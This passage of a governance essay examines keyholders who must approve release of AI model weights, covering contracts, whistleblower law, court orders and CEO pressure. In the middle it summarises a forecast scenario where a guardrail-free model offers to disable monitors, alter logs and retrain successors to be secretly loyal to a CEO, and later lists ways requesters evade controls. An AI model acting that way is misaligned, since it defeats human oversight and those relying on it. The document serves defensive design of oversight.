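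The company must not be able to withdraw these promises once a dispute begins. In *Schoon v. Troy Corporation* (2008), a Delaware company removed from its bylaws a promise to advance former directors' legal costs, then made claims against one of them. The court upheld the change. The state legislature changed the law the next year, so a company generally can't remove such a right after the conduct in dispute unless its rules already allowed that. An outside keyholder who relies on a contract should have the same protection written into it.

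Even a binding promise does little to protect a keyholder if the company is bankrupt or refuses to pay. Insurance or money held in a separate trust would help, but ordinary directors' policies often exclude claims by the insured company against its own people. A keyholder who refuses the chief executive has most reason to fear a claim from the company, so someone should check the policy for this exclusion before she accepts the role.

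The company's lawyers can't fill this gap, because they represent the company. When one of them tells the keyholder at 19:00 that refusing would breach her contract, she should be able to call a lawyer of her own who already knows the contract, has signed the confidentiality agreement and can bill a fund the chief executive doesn't control.

Finally, a keyholder needs permission to report what she has seen to the board, regulators and legislators. AI companies have used contracts to stop people talking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A keyholder shouldn't have to depend on the press, so her contract should list the people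 she may tell, both while she holds the role and after she leaves.

### Whistleblower laws and people who aren't employees

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who disclose something, but a keyholder's main act is to refuse. These laws also tend to protect employees, whereas the most independent keyholders would come from outside the company.

| Law | Keyholder on the staff | Paid outside contractor | Unpaid outsider |
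|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Probably covered. | Generally not. | No. |
| **EU whistleblower directive** | Covered for breaches of listed EU laws. | Covered on the same terms. | Volunteers and board members are covered. |
| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed)** | Covered. | Covered against whoever pays her. | No. |

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers developers of the most advanced models. Its special whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that results in death, injury or loss of property, so a keyholder employed by a developer has a good claim to be covered. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing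 evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not cover contractors, board members or outside evaluators, though a full-time contractor might persuade a court that she is really an employee. The law also has a gap where keyholders most need protection. A covered employee can report a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the chief executive wanted a private copy of the weights so that he could direct cyberattacks himself, that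 danger would fall outside the definition, however large the attacks.

Reports of broken laws have wider protection, and a company can extend it to reports that its keyholders were bypassed. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its framework that no weights would leave without three keyholders' approval, bypassing the keyholders would violate state law, and any employee in California could report it to the authorities with protection from retaliation. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. But the fine for retaliating is only up to $10,000, so most of the deterrent has to come from the employee's own lawsuit.

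The EU's 2019 directive covers far more people. It protects contractors, volunteers, shareholders and non-executive directors who learn of a breach through their work, and LawAI notes that it also extends to family members. Under the AI Act's timetable, the directive covers reports of breaches of that Act from August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, so a report that the security around the weights was a sham could qualify. But a keyholder in California who works for an American company can't count on European law, and neither the directive nor the AI Act covers much national security work.

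The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would suit keyholders better than SB 53. It would protect reports of any security lapse that could let someone acquire a leading AI system "by theft or other means". A chief executive who quietly deleted the keyholder rule would arguably create such a lapse. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and no contract could waive its protections. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 and offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, but as of August Congress had enacted neither. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire.

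Even if it passes, the bill would apply only to employers who pay the person for her work. An unpaid keyholder would have no protection, and one paid by an independent foundation might be protected only against the foundation. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, but doubling a small annual retainer wouldn't deter an AI company. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, noticed a similar gap for outside evaluators. They propose covering anyone a company gives access, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or related safety information. This would include most outside keyholders. They would also protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state's AI law. A keyholder who refused because the purpose was suspicious but legal would still depend on her contract for protection.

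The state protections may not last either. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, which might include parts of SB 53. The trend since then has favoured the states. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in early December and notes that none would override stronger state laws.

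### Secrets she may not tell

A keyholder who reports wrongdoing may have to reveal trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects any individual, employee or not, who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, or warnings about something dangerous but lawful.

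Classified information is much more restricted. Passing it to someone without clearance can be a crime, and American law has no general defence for doing so in the public interest. A cleared keyholder who learned at a secret briefing that the agency planned something unlawful could usually report it to the agency's inspector general or to a congressional intelligence committee. She couldn't describe it to her own lawyer, or to the board's chair if he had no clearance. SB 53 would help little, because it excludes risks from lawful federal activity and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

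She can still refuse under these limits. She can write that nobody confirmed the purpose or explained why a smaller release wouldn't be enough, without revealing anything she heard in the secure room. Uncleared keyholders would then know which answers were missing, but not why.

### Can a company bind its own board?

All these promises come from the company, and its board may later regret them. A contract normally still binds the company if the board changes its mind or its directors are replaced. But the board can break the contract and pay damages, and a keyholder would have trouble proving that a forbidden release had caused her any loss. She would need a court order to stop the release, and she might learn of it only after someone had copied the weights.

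Some contracts may also take too much authority from a company's directors, whom Delaware law generally puts in charge of its business. In 2024 the state's Court of Chancery held that an investment bank, Moelis & Company, had done this in an agreement that required its founder's consent to many decisions. The legislature amended the law within months to let companies make such agreements with shareholders. A veto over copies of the weights is far narrower than the founder's rights were, and lenders routinely restrict what borrowers may sell, so a court would probably uphold it. But keyholders who own no shares can't rely on the amendment, so a company could reduce the doubt by putting the veto in its charter. Amending a charter normally takes a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval, so the board couldn't then change the rule alone, though this adds little protection if the chief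 executive controls most of the votes.

Publishing the rule in a safety framework under SB 53 gives the state a reason to enforce it, but a company can revise its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The legal and cryptographic protections therefore depend on each other. A divided key can stop a release that a court would be too slow to prevent. The contract makes it harder for the company to sue the keyholders for using their key shares as agreed, or to order its engineers to build a way around them.

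### Court orders and government demands

A private contract can't override a court order. If a judge orders the company to hand over a copy of the weights, perhaps to an expert in a lawsuit, the company can't refuse on the grounds that its keyholders disapprove. A federal injunction also binds a company's agents and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey, so a keyholder who blocked the release could face fines or jail for contempt.

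Inability to comply is a defence to contempt, but courts are suspicious of people who arrange their own inability. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple had put money in a Cook Islands trust. Its terms allowed the foreign trustee to refuse to return the money if an American court ordered the couple to bring it back, and the trustee refused. A federal appeals court upheld the finding of contempt against the couple, partly because it doubted that they had really given up control. Courts might treat a company the same way if it recruited foreign keyholders so that it could defy judges. The company would have a better case if it had recruited them to guard against its own executives and had told them to obey valid orders.

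Keys have no special legal protection. In 2013 the FBI obtained orders for the encryption keys of Lavabit, an email service. Its owner, Ladar Levison, delivered them as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge held him in contempt and fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He then gave up the keys and closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding the following year. Secrecy orders had stopped him from telling his customers, and keyholders could face similar orders. Their contracts should let them tell their own lawyers about a demand, and tell each other where the order allows it.

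When an official makes a demand, the keyholder should ask what legal power it rests on. An urgent call from a general is a request, and she can treat it as evidence about the purpose. A court order is binding. Once her lawyer has confirmed that it is genuine and covers this copy, her duty becomes ministerial, meaning that she must carry out the order without judging its purpose, though the company can still ask the court to suspend it during an appeal. Orders under emergency statutes are harder to assess. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to keep renewing, lets the president require companies to give certain government orders priority. It also protects companies from damages for complying and makes wilful refusal a crime. It is unclear whether the Act could force a company to hand over model weights. A keyholder who received such an order at 22:00 with a midnight deadline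 would need a lawyer's answer within two hours. She could make the mistake of refusing a valid order or complying with an invalid one, and only the refusal would be a crime.

Congress is more likely to demand the keyholders' records than the weights. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress and to check how they retain documents. If the keyholders had approved the chief executive's request, a committee might ask months later what each of them knew at the time. A keyholder who had written down whom she called and what they told her could answer from her notes, which would also be her best defence in either lawsuit.

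## How each kind of keyholder fails under pressure from leadership

A chief executive who wants the weights can replace keyholders, rewrite the procedure, declare an emergency, withhold facts, appeal to keyholders' loyalty or financial interests, or bypass the keys. A keyholder's notes may protect her in court later, but she still has to deal with this pressure when he makes the request.

A procedural keyholder usually fails by correctly following the procedure. If the chief executive prepares a request carefully, every step will be in order and the keyholder will have to approve it. A judging keyholder may refuse the same request, so the chief executive has to persuade her, wear her down or remove her. She tends to fail by deferring to him, by resigning, or by holding out until somebody else gives in.

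| Means of pressure | How a procedural keyholder fails | How a judging keyholder fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Replacing the keyholder** | Accepts a properly appointed successor, who approves. | Resigns or loses the post, and her successor approves. |
| **Rewriting the procedure** | Applies the new text. | Treats the change as management's business, or loses her right to judge. |
| **Declaring an emergency** | Follows the emergency steps, which are shorter. | Defers, because refusing might cost lives tonight. |
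| **Withholding facts** | Approves, because no step asks for the missing fact. | Believes the story, or doubts it and can't prove anything. |
| **Appealing to loyalty or money** | Overlooks a missing step for a friend. | Finds a respectable reason to say yes, or gives way when colleagues turn on her. |
| **Going around the keys** | Never receives a request. | Never receives a request. |

### Replacing the keyholder

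In 1973 Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor in the US Justice Department, was investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. He had subpoenaed President Richard Nixon's tape recordings and would not accept a compromise. On Saturday, 20 October, Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would remove Cox only for "extraordinary improprieties", so he refused and resigned. The order passed to his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. Nixon's chief of staff reminded Ruckelshaus that the order came from his commander in chief, but he also refused and left office. The third in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, had made no promise to the Senate and believed the president had the authority to dismiss Cox. Bork carried out the order that evening.

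The two refusals delayed Cox's dismissal by only a few hours, because each one passed the decision to the next person and Nixon needed only one of the three to comply. But they had a large effect on what happened next. The public learned that two of the president's own appointees would rather lose their jobs than carry out his order. Hundreds of thousands of telegrams reached Washington, and members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach him. Three days after the dismissals, Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes that Cox had demanded. Within two weeks there was a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, and Nixon promised not to dismiss him unless congressional leaders from both parties agreed. Jaworski went to the Supreme Court for more tapes and won, and Nixon resigned in August 1974.

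The refusals could have this effect because Bork had done nothing irreversible. The tapes still existed, and Jaworski inherited Cox's staff and evidence. If Nixon had instead wanted a copy of a file, he would have had it by Saturday night, and the telegrams of protest could not have retrieved it.

A quorum resists replacement better than a line of succession does. If three of five keyholders must approve, a chief executive with no supporters among them has to replace three people, while one with two supporters has to replace only one. It is a mistake for a keyholder to resign if the chief executive can fill the vacancy quickly. Richardson's resignation was honourable and informed the public, but a keyholder can withhold her approval only while she holds the post.

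How easily the company can replace a keyholder also depends on how it built the lock. With approval software, an administrator can replace one name with another in a minute. With a divided key, a dismissed keyholder still has her share, and the company needs three holders to rebuild the key before it can issue a new one. Procedural keyholders would help rebuild it once they had seen a valid letter of appointment, while judging keyholders could ask why the company dismissed their colleague an hour after she refused a request.

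When a keyholder is dismissed, her colleagues might not get a clear answer about why. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave "breach of trust" as its reason for the dismissals in October, while the three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. They had been involved in investigating a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they published a letter responding to the allegations against them, and that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Either side may be right. A dismissed keyholder and her employer could give the same two accounts, and her colleagues would have to decide that night whether to accept her successor.

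### Rewriting the procedure

A strict procedural official in Bork's place would have had grounds to refuse. A Justice Department regulation in force that Saturday protected Cox from dismissal except for extraordinary improprieties, and nobody had accused him of any. Bork revoked the regulation the following Tuesday. In November a federal judge, Gerhard Gesell, ruled that the dismissal had been illegal. By then the department had created a nearly identical office for Jaworski, and Gesell called the revocation a ruse to get rid of Cox.

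The regulation still forbade the dismissal on Saturday, so an official who checked only procedure would have found a violation. If Nixon's staff had arranged the revocation on Friday, the same official would have found nothing wrong. A court might still have recognized the revocation as a trick, but Gesell's actual ruling came more than three weeks after Cox had lost his job, and Cox did not return.

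A company can protect its keyholders from last-minute rule changes by requiring their consent to amendments. But a patient chief executive can propose an amendment in March for a request he intends to make in October, and describe it as tidying up. Suppose the rules say that keyholders must "be satisfied that the purpose is permitted", and the new version says they must "confirm that the form states a permitted purpose". A judging keyholder who agrees to this change will have become a procedural one by October, perhaps without noticing. Even if she notices, she may let it pass, because objecting to a colleague's drafting seems petty when nobody is asking for any weights.

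### Declaring an emergency

In an emergency, a procedural keyholder has fewer steps to check, and a judging keyholder has to weigh the harm that refusing might do. Forethought expects leaders to face less scrutiny during crises such as war, pandemics and political instability. It is concerned with governments rushing AI into use, but a keyholder who hears that people are in danger is under similar pressure to skip her questions.

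The best-known field experiment on urgent orders took place in hospitals. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown "Dr. Smith" telephone 22 nurses on evening ward duty and ask each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. The hospitals did not allow doctors to order drugs by telephone and had not cleared this one for use. The caller said he would sign the order when he reached the ward in about ten minutes, but wanted the drug to start working before then. Twenty-one of the nurses prepared the dose and set off to give it before an observer stopped them. The capsules contained only sugar. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses and to nursing students, nearly all predicted that they would refuse.

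A nurse who checked procedure would have caught the problem, because the order broke several written rules. The experiment therefore shows people neglecting a procedural duty under pressure from a superior. The promise to sign later resembles the late confirmation that the Clipper rules allowed.

In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson changed the conditions by having a doctor whom the nurses knew by name order an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug, and by leaving the nurses free to talk to colleagues. This time 16 of 18 nurses did not comply. Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's dangers, and can behave naturally with the people around them, will not give an overdose merely because a doctor orders it.

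Both studies were small, and the second changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from knowing the drug and how much from having other people around. In the eleven years between them, nurses had also become more willing to question doctors, and hospitals more afraid of lawsuits. Hofling's nurses may also have been less foolish than they seem, because they had never heard of Astroten and had little basis for deciding that the doctor was wrong about it.

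Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s give better evidence about how other people's presence affects obedience, because he varied one condition at a time. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person, who was an actor, increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers went to the maximum, 450 volts. In another, the volunteer worked alongside two actors posing as fellow volunteers, who quit at 150 and 210 volts, and four of 40 volunteers continued to the end. When the volunteer did a minor task while somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. A keyholder contributes one approval of three and never touches the file, so her role is closer to the minor task than to pressing the switch.

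The psychologist Gina Perry, who went through Milgram's archive, cast doubt on these figures. She found that the experimenter often departed from his script and that many volunteers had suspected the shocks were fake. The volunteers were also strangers who spent an hour in a laboratory and had no career to lose. Jerry Burger repeated part of the study in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and found that a single dissenter made little difference. After seeing someone refuse, 63 percent of volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 70 percent otherwise. Two dissenters may have much more effect than one, or Milgram's result may have depended on details that Burger didn't reproduce.

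Other psychologists, including Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, think the volunteers were helping with science they believed in more than obeying orders. Burger's recordings fit this explanation. The experimenter had four scripted replies for a reluctant volunteer, and the last was "You have no other choice, you must go on." Nobody who heard that reply went on. A direct order didn't work on Ruckelshaus either. A chief executive who understood this would tell a keyholder that the agency's staff were in danger and that he needed her help, rather than order her to approve.

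None of this research involves model weights, and keyholders, unlike Milgram's volunteers, know that refusing is part of their job. Still, the research suggests two easy precautions. Keyholders should see enough ordinary requests, real or invented, to recognise a strange one, as the nurses recognised an overdose of Valium. They should also learn of each other's refusals quickly, which needn't weaken their independence if each writes down a provisional decision first.

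### Withholding facts: OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. On paper, the board was about as strong as a group of judging keyholders could be. It governed the whole organisation through a non-profit, and its independent directors owned no shares. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples.

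Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. If so, the board couldn't have asked beforehand whether the product was ready. In a 2024 podcast, Toner also said that Altman hadn't disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund and had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

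Two other accounts are closer to a keyholder's work. One is *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 that draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. It reports that after OpenAI made its 2019 deal with Microsoft, some people on the team of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, believed Microsoft had got wider access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. If they were right, people inside OpenAI had accepted a release based on a false account of its scope.

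The other comes from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

A procedural keyholder would have accepted that claim if the rules let the chief executive report the lawyers' decision, and rejected it if they required a lawyer's own signature. A judging keyholder could have called the lawyers under either rule. But she would have had to suspect something first, and an exemption from a routine review doesn't look suspicious.

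By the autumn of 2023 the directors were suspicious. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," Tasha McCauley testified, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. They had no independent source of information, so they turned to Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, who wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever did not send it to Altman because, as the Marketing AI Institute quotes him, Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

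Sutskever's deposition shows how few sources the directors relied on. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and it hadn't occurred to him to speak to several of the people the memo named. He said afterwards that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors had rightly stopped relying on one source, but they came to rely heavily on another. This left them badly placed to defend the memo when the company demanded an explanation, even if every word of it was true.

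### Loyalty, money and being outlasted

The demand came within hours. McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Good Morning America recounts that Microsoft, the largest investor, announced it had hired both men to lead a new AI department. Some other investors considered suing the directors. A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, was now in doubt.

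凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, says that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. The board had made Murati interim chief executive, but she worked to bring Altman back, and the directors replaced her. Four days after Altman's dismissal, the board agreed to his return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

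The people involved still disagree about what this proves. In one reading, the directors had good reason to distrust Altman, and lost because he had more support than they did. Toner testified that no single event led to the decision, and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). On this reading, the board had never really controlled Altman, because it could dismiss him only with the staff's consent.

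In the other reading, an inexperienced board mishandled a quarrel. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told a court in May 2026 the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" for which the board had offered little justification. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported him as saying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the directors.

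He was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder, had brought against OpenAI. The trial produced much of this evidence but did not settle which account is right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The evidence from WilmerHale's investigation is also limited, because OpenAI published only its own summary and the board that received the findings existed because of Altman's return. But the investigators' criticism of the process is hard to dismiss, since Sutskever himself testified that the process was rushed.

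Keyholders can learn from the collapse whichever reading is correct. The directors had the legal power to decide, but they needed other people to act on the decision. Someone had to run the company on Monday, and engineers had to keep coming to work. Sutskever recalled that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that Toner replied, in effect, that this could be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever disagreed, and later said he signed the letter to save the company. Murati has said much the same about her own part. Neither had to decide that Altman was honest, because their doubts about him mattered less once keeping the company together was at stake.

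Unlike the directors, a keyholder can refuse without anyone's cooperation, and an encrypted file stays encrypted however angry the staff are. She could still face similar pressure. If a release would win a contract worth billions, employees with shares have a reason to resent the three people blocking it, and she may work with those employees or own shares herself. She will find it easier to hold out if she can explain why she refused. The board announced a conclusion without examples and asked 770 people to trust it. If she refuses in writing and lists which answers are missing, her colleagues can check her reasons.

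A procedural keyholder is less exposed to pressure from leadership. Leadership has little to gain by pressuring her, because she must approve a complete request anyway and anyone can see whether a request lacks a signature. A judging keyholder who gives in can say she changed her mind. An indemnity will pay for her lawyers, but it can't restore friendships or the value of her shares, so shares in the company are a poor way to pay her.

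Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance that the present board will dismiss Altman again. That is a columnist's opinion, and the new directors may be satisfied with his work. But a chief executive who survives a challenge usually faces a more sympathetic group next time, so a keyholder scheme may be weakest just after keyholders have refused a leader and lost.

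### Going around the keys

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of advanced AI, published a scenario in which a chief executive takes control of the world without asking for a copy of a model. It is set in 2027 at a fictional company, OpenBrain, where AI systems already do most of the research. The chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has access to a model without guardrails, and nobody logs his conversations with it.

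He asks the model whether it could make the company's next AI systems secretly loyal to him. It replies that it could, if someone disabled certain monitors, altered some logs and gave it access to some databases and computing clusters. He already has many of the necessary permissions. To get the rest, he tells a few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams that he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats. The company has recently discovered Chinese spies, so the story is believable. Copies of the model then retrain OpenBrain's systems on doctored data, and each generation passes the hidden loyalty to the next. By the time the government sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, the systems advising the committee are already loyal to him.

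Five keyholders guarding OpenBrain's weights would have received no requests that summer, because the chief executive is using a model already unlocked for use inside the company and never needs a copy outside it. A keyholder who judged legitimacy perfectly would therefore have done no better than one who approved everything.

The scenario explicitly assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend but nobody can reliably check what goals a system has, that one company is far ahead, and that its chief executive wants power and uses the opportunity to seize it. The team's guesses at the probability that a chief executive becomes a dictator with AI range from 2 to 20 percent, assuming that AI systems don't take over themselves. Guesses from one group that vary tenfold are weak evidence of how likely this is. But the point about keys doesn't depend on these guesses, because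 it follows from where the locks are.

Locks would also have helped at the two points in the scenario where the chief executive needed other people: to grant him the remaining access and to switch off the monitors. According to a note to the scenario, a more mature company would give even its chief executive only the access he needed, and would require several people to authorize more. Keyholders could be those people. Their approval would then be needed for unmonitored use of a guardrail-free model, any shutdown of the monitors, and any retraining outside the normal process, as well as for copying the weights. The cover story could still get past procedural keyholders, because a confidential investigation that the head of security has approved may satisfy every step of their procedure. A judging keyholder could ask who outside the chief executive's circle knew about the investigation.

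Approving use and retraining as well as releases of copies would be much more work for the keyholders. Copies might be released twenty times a year, but researchers use and retrain models all day. The keyholders would have to review only exceptions, such as a request to use a model without logs, which should be rare enough to examine properly.

### When nobody else has to agree

Those employees on OpenBrain's security team could have refused. Forethought points out that officials and soldiers limit a government by refusing unlawful orders and by carrying them out slowly, and that a large bureaucracy has enough friction to frustrate a leader even when nobody objects. It adds that needing many people has similarly restrained company leaders. AI systems that work quickly and without complaint would weaken both restraints.

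A company could end up with such systems without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's illustrations, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will then follow legal but unethical instructions that the engineers it replaced might have refused.

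OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 complicates this argument. The staff had enormous power because the company was worth little without them, and they used that power to restore the chief executive. If AI had been able to do their work, their threat to leave would have been weaker, and the board might have won. Automation weakens employees whichever side they take, so it doesn't necessarily help a chief executive in a fight with directors who can take away his access to the AI.

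The change is mostly bad for keyholders. A judging keyholder depends on people who see things she can't, like the two engineers in the example request whose warning reached her at 20:00. An AI system might remove the guardrails in an hour and tell nobody. She would also become one of the few people left whose refusal could stop anything, so the pressure a chief executive once had to spread over hundreds of employees would fall on five keyholders.

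Forethought sees an advantage in AI workers because they automatically create records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. Keyholders could receive an alert whenever an AI system started removing a model's guardrails. The alert would replace the engineers' warning only if the chief executive couldn't edit the records or instruct the system that reads them. Forethought considers the problem more serious in government than in companies, because governments are larger and may legitimately use force.

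### The example request under pressure

Suppose that the chief executive's request at 18:00 is a pretext, and that he wants a private copy.

If the five keyholders check only procedure, the leader hardly needs to pressure them. They confirm the signatures, the cluster and the fingerprint, and three approve by 18:30. Suppose instead that one of them notices that the file lacks the agency letter the rules require. The leader's office invokes an emergency clause that allows the letter to follow within a day. This makes the file complete again, and the weights are on the private cluster that evening. The letter never arrives, so the keyholders correctly record a breach the next day.

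If the keyholders judge legitimacy, the chief executive needs more time to get their approval. Two approve by 19:30 because they have trusted the head of security for years, and he needs one more. The third, a security expert, refuses in writing because nobody has named an official who will read the logs. The fourth, a former official, hesitates, and the chief executive calls him. He says that people at the agency are in danger, that he can't discuss it on this line, and that he has always valued the former official's judgment, but he doesn't order him to approve. Then he calls the fifth keyholder, a lawyer, and mentions that her contract is due for renewal. She is so angry that she resigns at 21:00.

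If the leader can fill the lawyer's seat that night, a cooperative successor gives the third approval at 22:15. If the rules make a new keyholder wait before voting, her resignation doesn't help him yet, and the outcome depends on the former official. The former official may give way if he believes that he is the only one still objecting. If he learns that the security expert has refused and that the lawyer resigned over a threat, he will know that he isn't alone and will have information he lacked at 19:30, so he will probably refuse as well.

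If midnight passes and the weights stay locked, the chief executive can ask again next month with a better story. Under the earlier assumption that each of five independent keyholders misses 30 percent of bad requests, one bad request has a 16.3 percent chance of getting three approvals. If the attempts were also independent of each other, he would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.837⁴) and an 83 percent chance in ten. Keyholders who remember the first request should do better than that, though those who are tired of him or have joined since may do worse.

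He may not need to ask the keyholders again, because his account has had unlogged access since the spring to the same guardrail-free model on the company's own machines. At 23:40 he withdraws the request, thanks the keyholders for their care, and then opens a session with that model.

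## Arrangements that combine both duties

A company can't have five people investigate every permission it grants, so it may want keyholders to check procedure for ordinary requests and judge legitimacy only for unusual ones. This works only if requests are sorted reliably, and a dishonest requester will try to get his sorted as ordinary. If the chief executive got his unlogged access in the spring as a routine permission, for example, nobody with a duty to judge legitimacy would have seen the request.

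### Triggers for a full review

A trigger is a fact about a request that moves it from the routine check to a full review. Software or a procedural keyholder should be able to establish that fact without judgment. "Suspicious purpose" would be a poor trigger, because someone would have to judge the purpose before deciding whether the request needs a full review. The five triggers below avoid this problem, though a requester could try to evade each one.

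| Trigger | Workable definition | How a requester might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| **Guardrail-free version** | The register doesn't list the file as having passed the standard tests for refusing harmful requests. | Ask for the ordinary model and strip out its refusals later. |
| **New destination** | The machines joined the approved list less than 90 days ago. | Add the cluster in the spring and use it for something harmless first. |
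| **Senior requester** | The requester, or anyone he is asking for, can dismiss or promote a person who must sign. | Have a junior engineer file the request and leave his name off it. |
| **Recent rule change** | Someone changed the rules, the approved lists or the group of keyholders in the past 90 days. | Wait until day 91. |
| **Secrecy or speed** | The form withholds the purpose, or sets a deadline shorter than a normal review. | Invent a dull purpose and allow plenty of time. |

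The 90 days are only an example. A longer period catches more patient requesters but sends more honest requests to review.

The first trigger is the easiest to avoid, so a request to copy any version of the model outside the company's monitored systems should get a full review. So should exceptional requests inside the company, such as a request to use a model without guardrails or logs, or to switch off a monitor.

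A requester can also split a request into pieces that each look routine. One engineer moves the weights to an internal test cluster, a second gives some outside accounts access to it, and a third turns off its logs for maintenance. Together these steps put an unmonitored model in private hands, but none of the three forms describes that result. American banks face a similar problem when customers split up cash deposits to avoid the report required for transactions above $10,000. Such splitting is a crime, and banks have to add up each customer's deposits over the day. A company could likewise add up everything that one person, project or cluster has received over the past year and apply the triggers to the total. This would sometimes delay an engineer whose innocent requests made a strange combination.

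A simpler tactic is relabelling, where the requester calls the guardrail-free model an "evaluation build" or a transfer to outside machines a "backup". The best defence is to prevent the requester from choosing the label. Software can identify the version from the fingerprint register and the destination from the machines' serial numbers, and ignore the names on the form.

### The same people or different people

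If the same five keyholders both check procedure and judge legitimacy, they see ordinary requests all year and can recognise a strange one. Nobody can wrongly assume that another group has judged it. Bond trustees already work this way, with a duty that becomes heavier after a default. But people who approve 980 complete forms a year get used to approving, and they may handle the next form the same way even after a trigger has marked it for a judgment of legitimacy.

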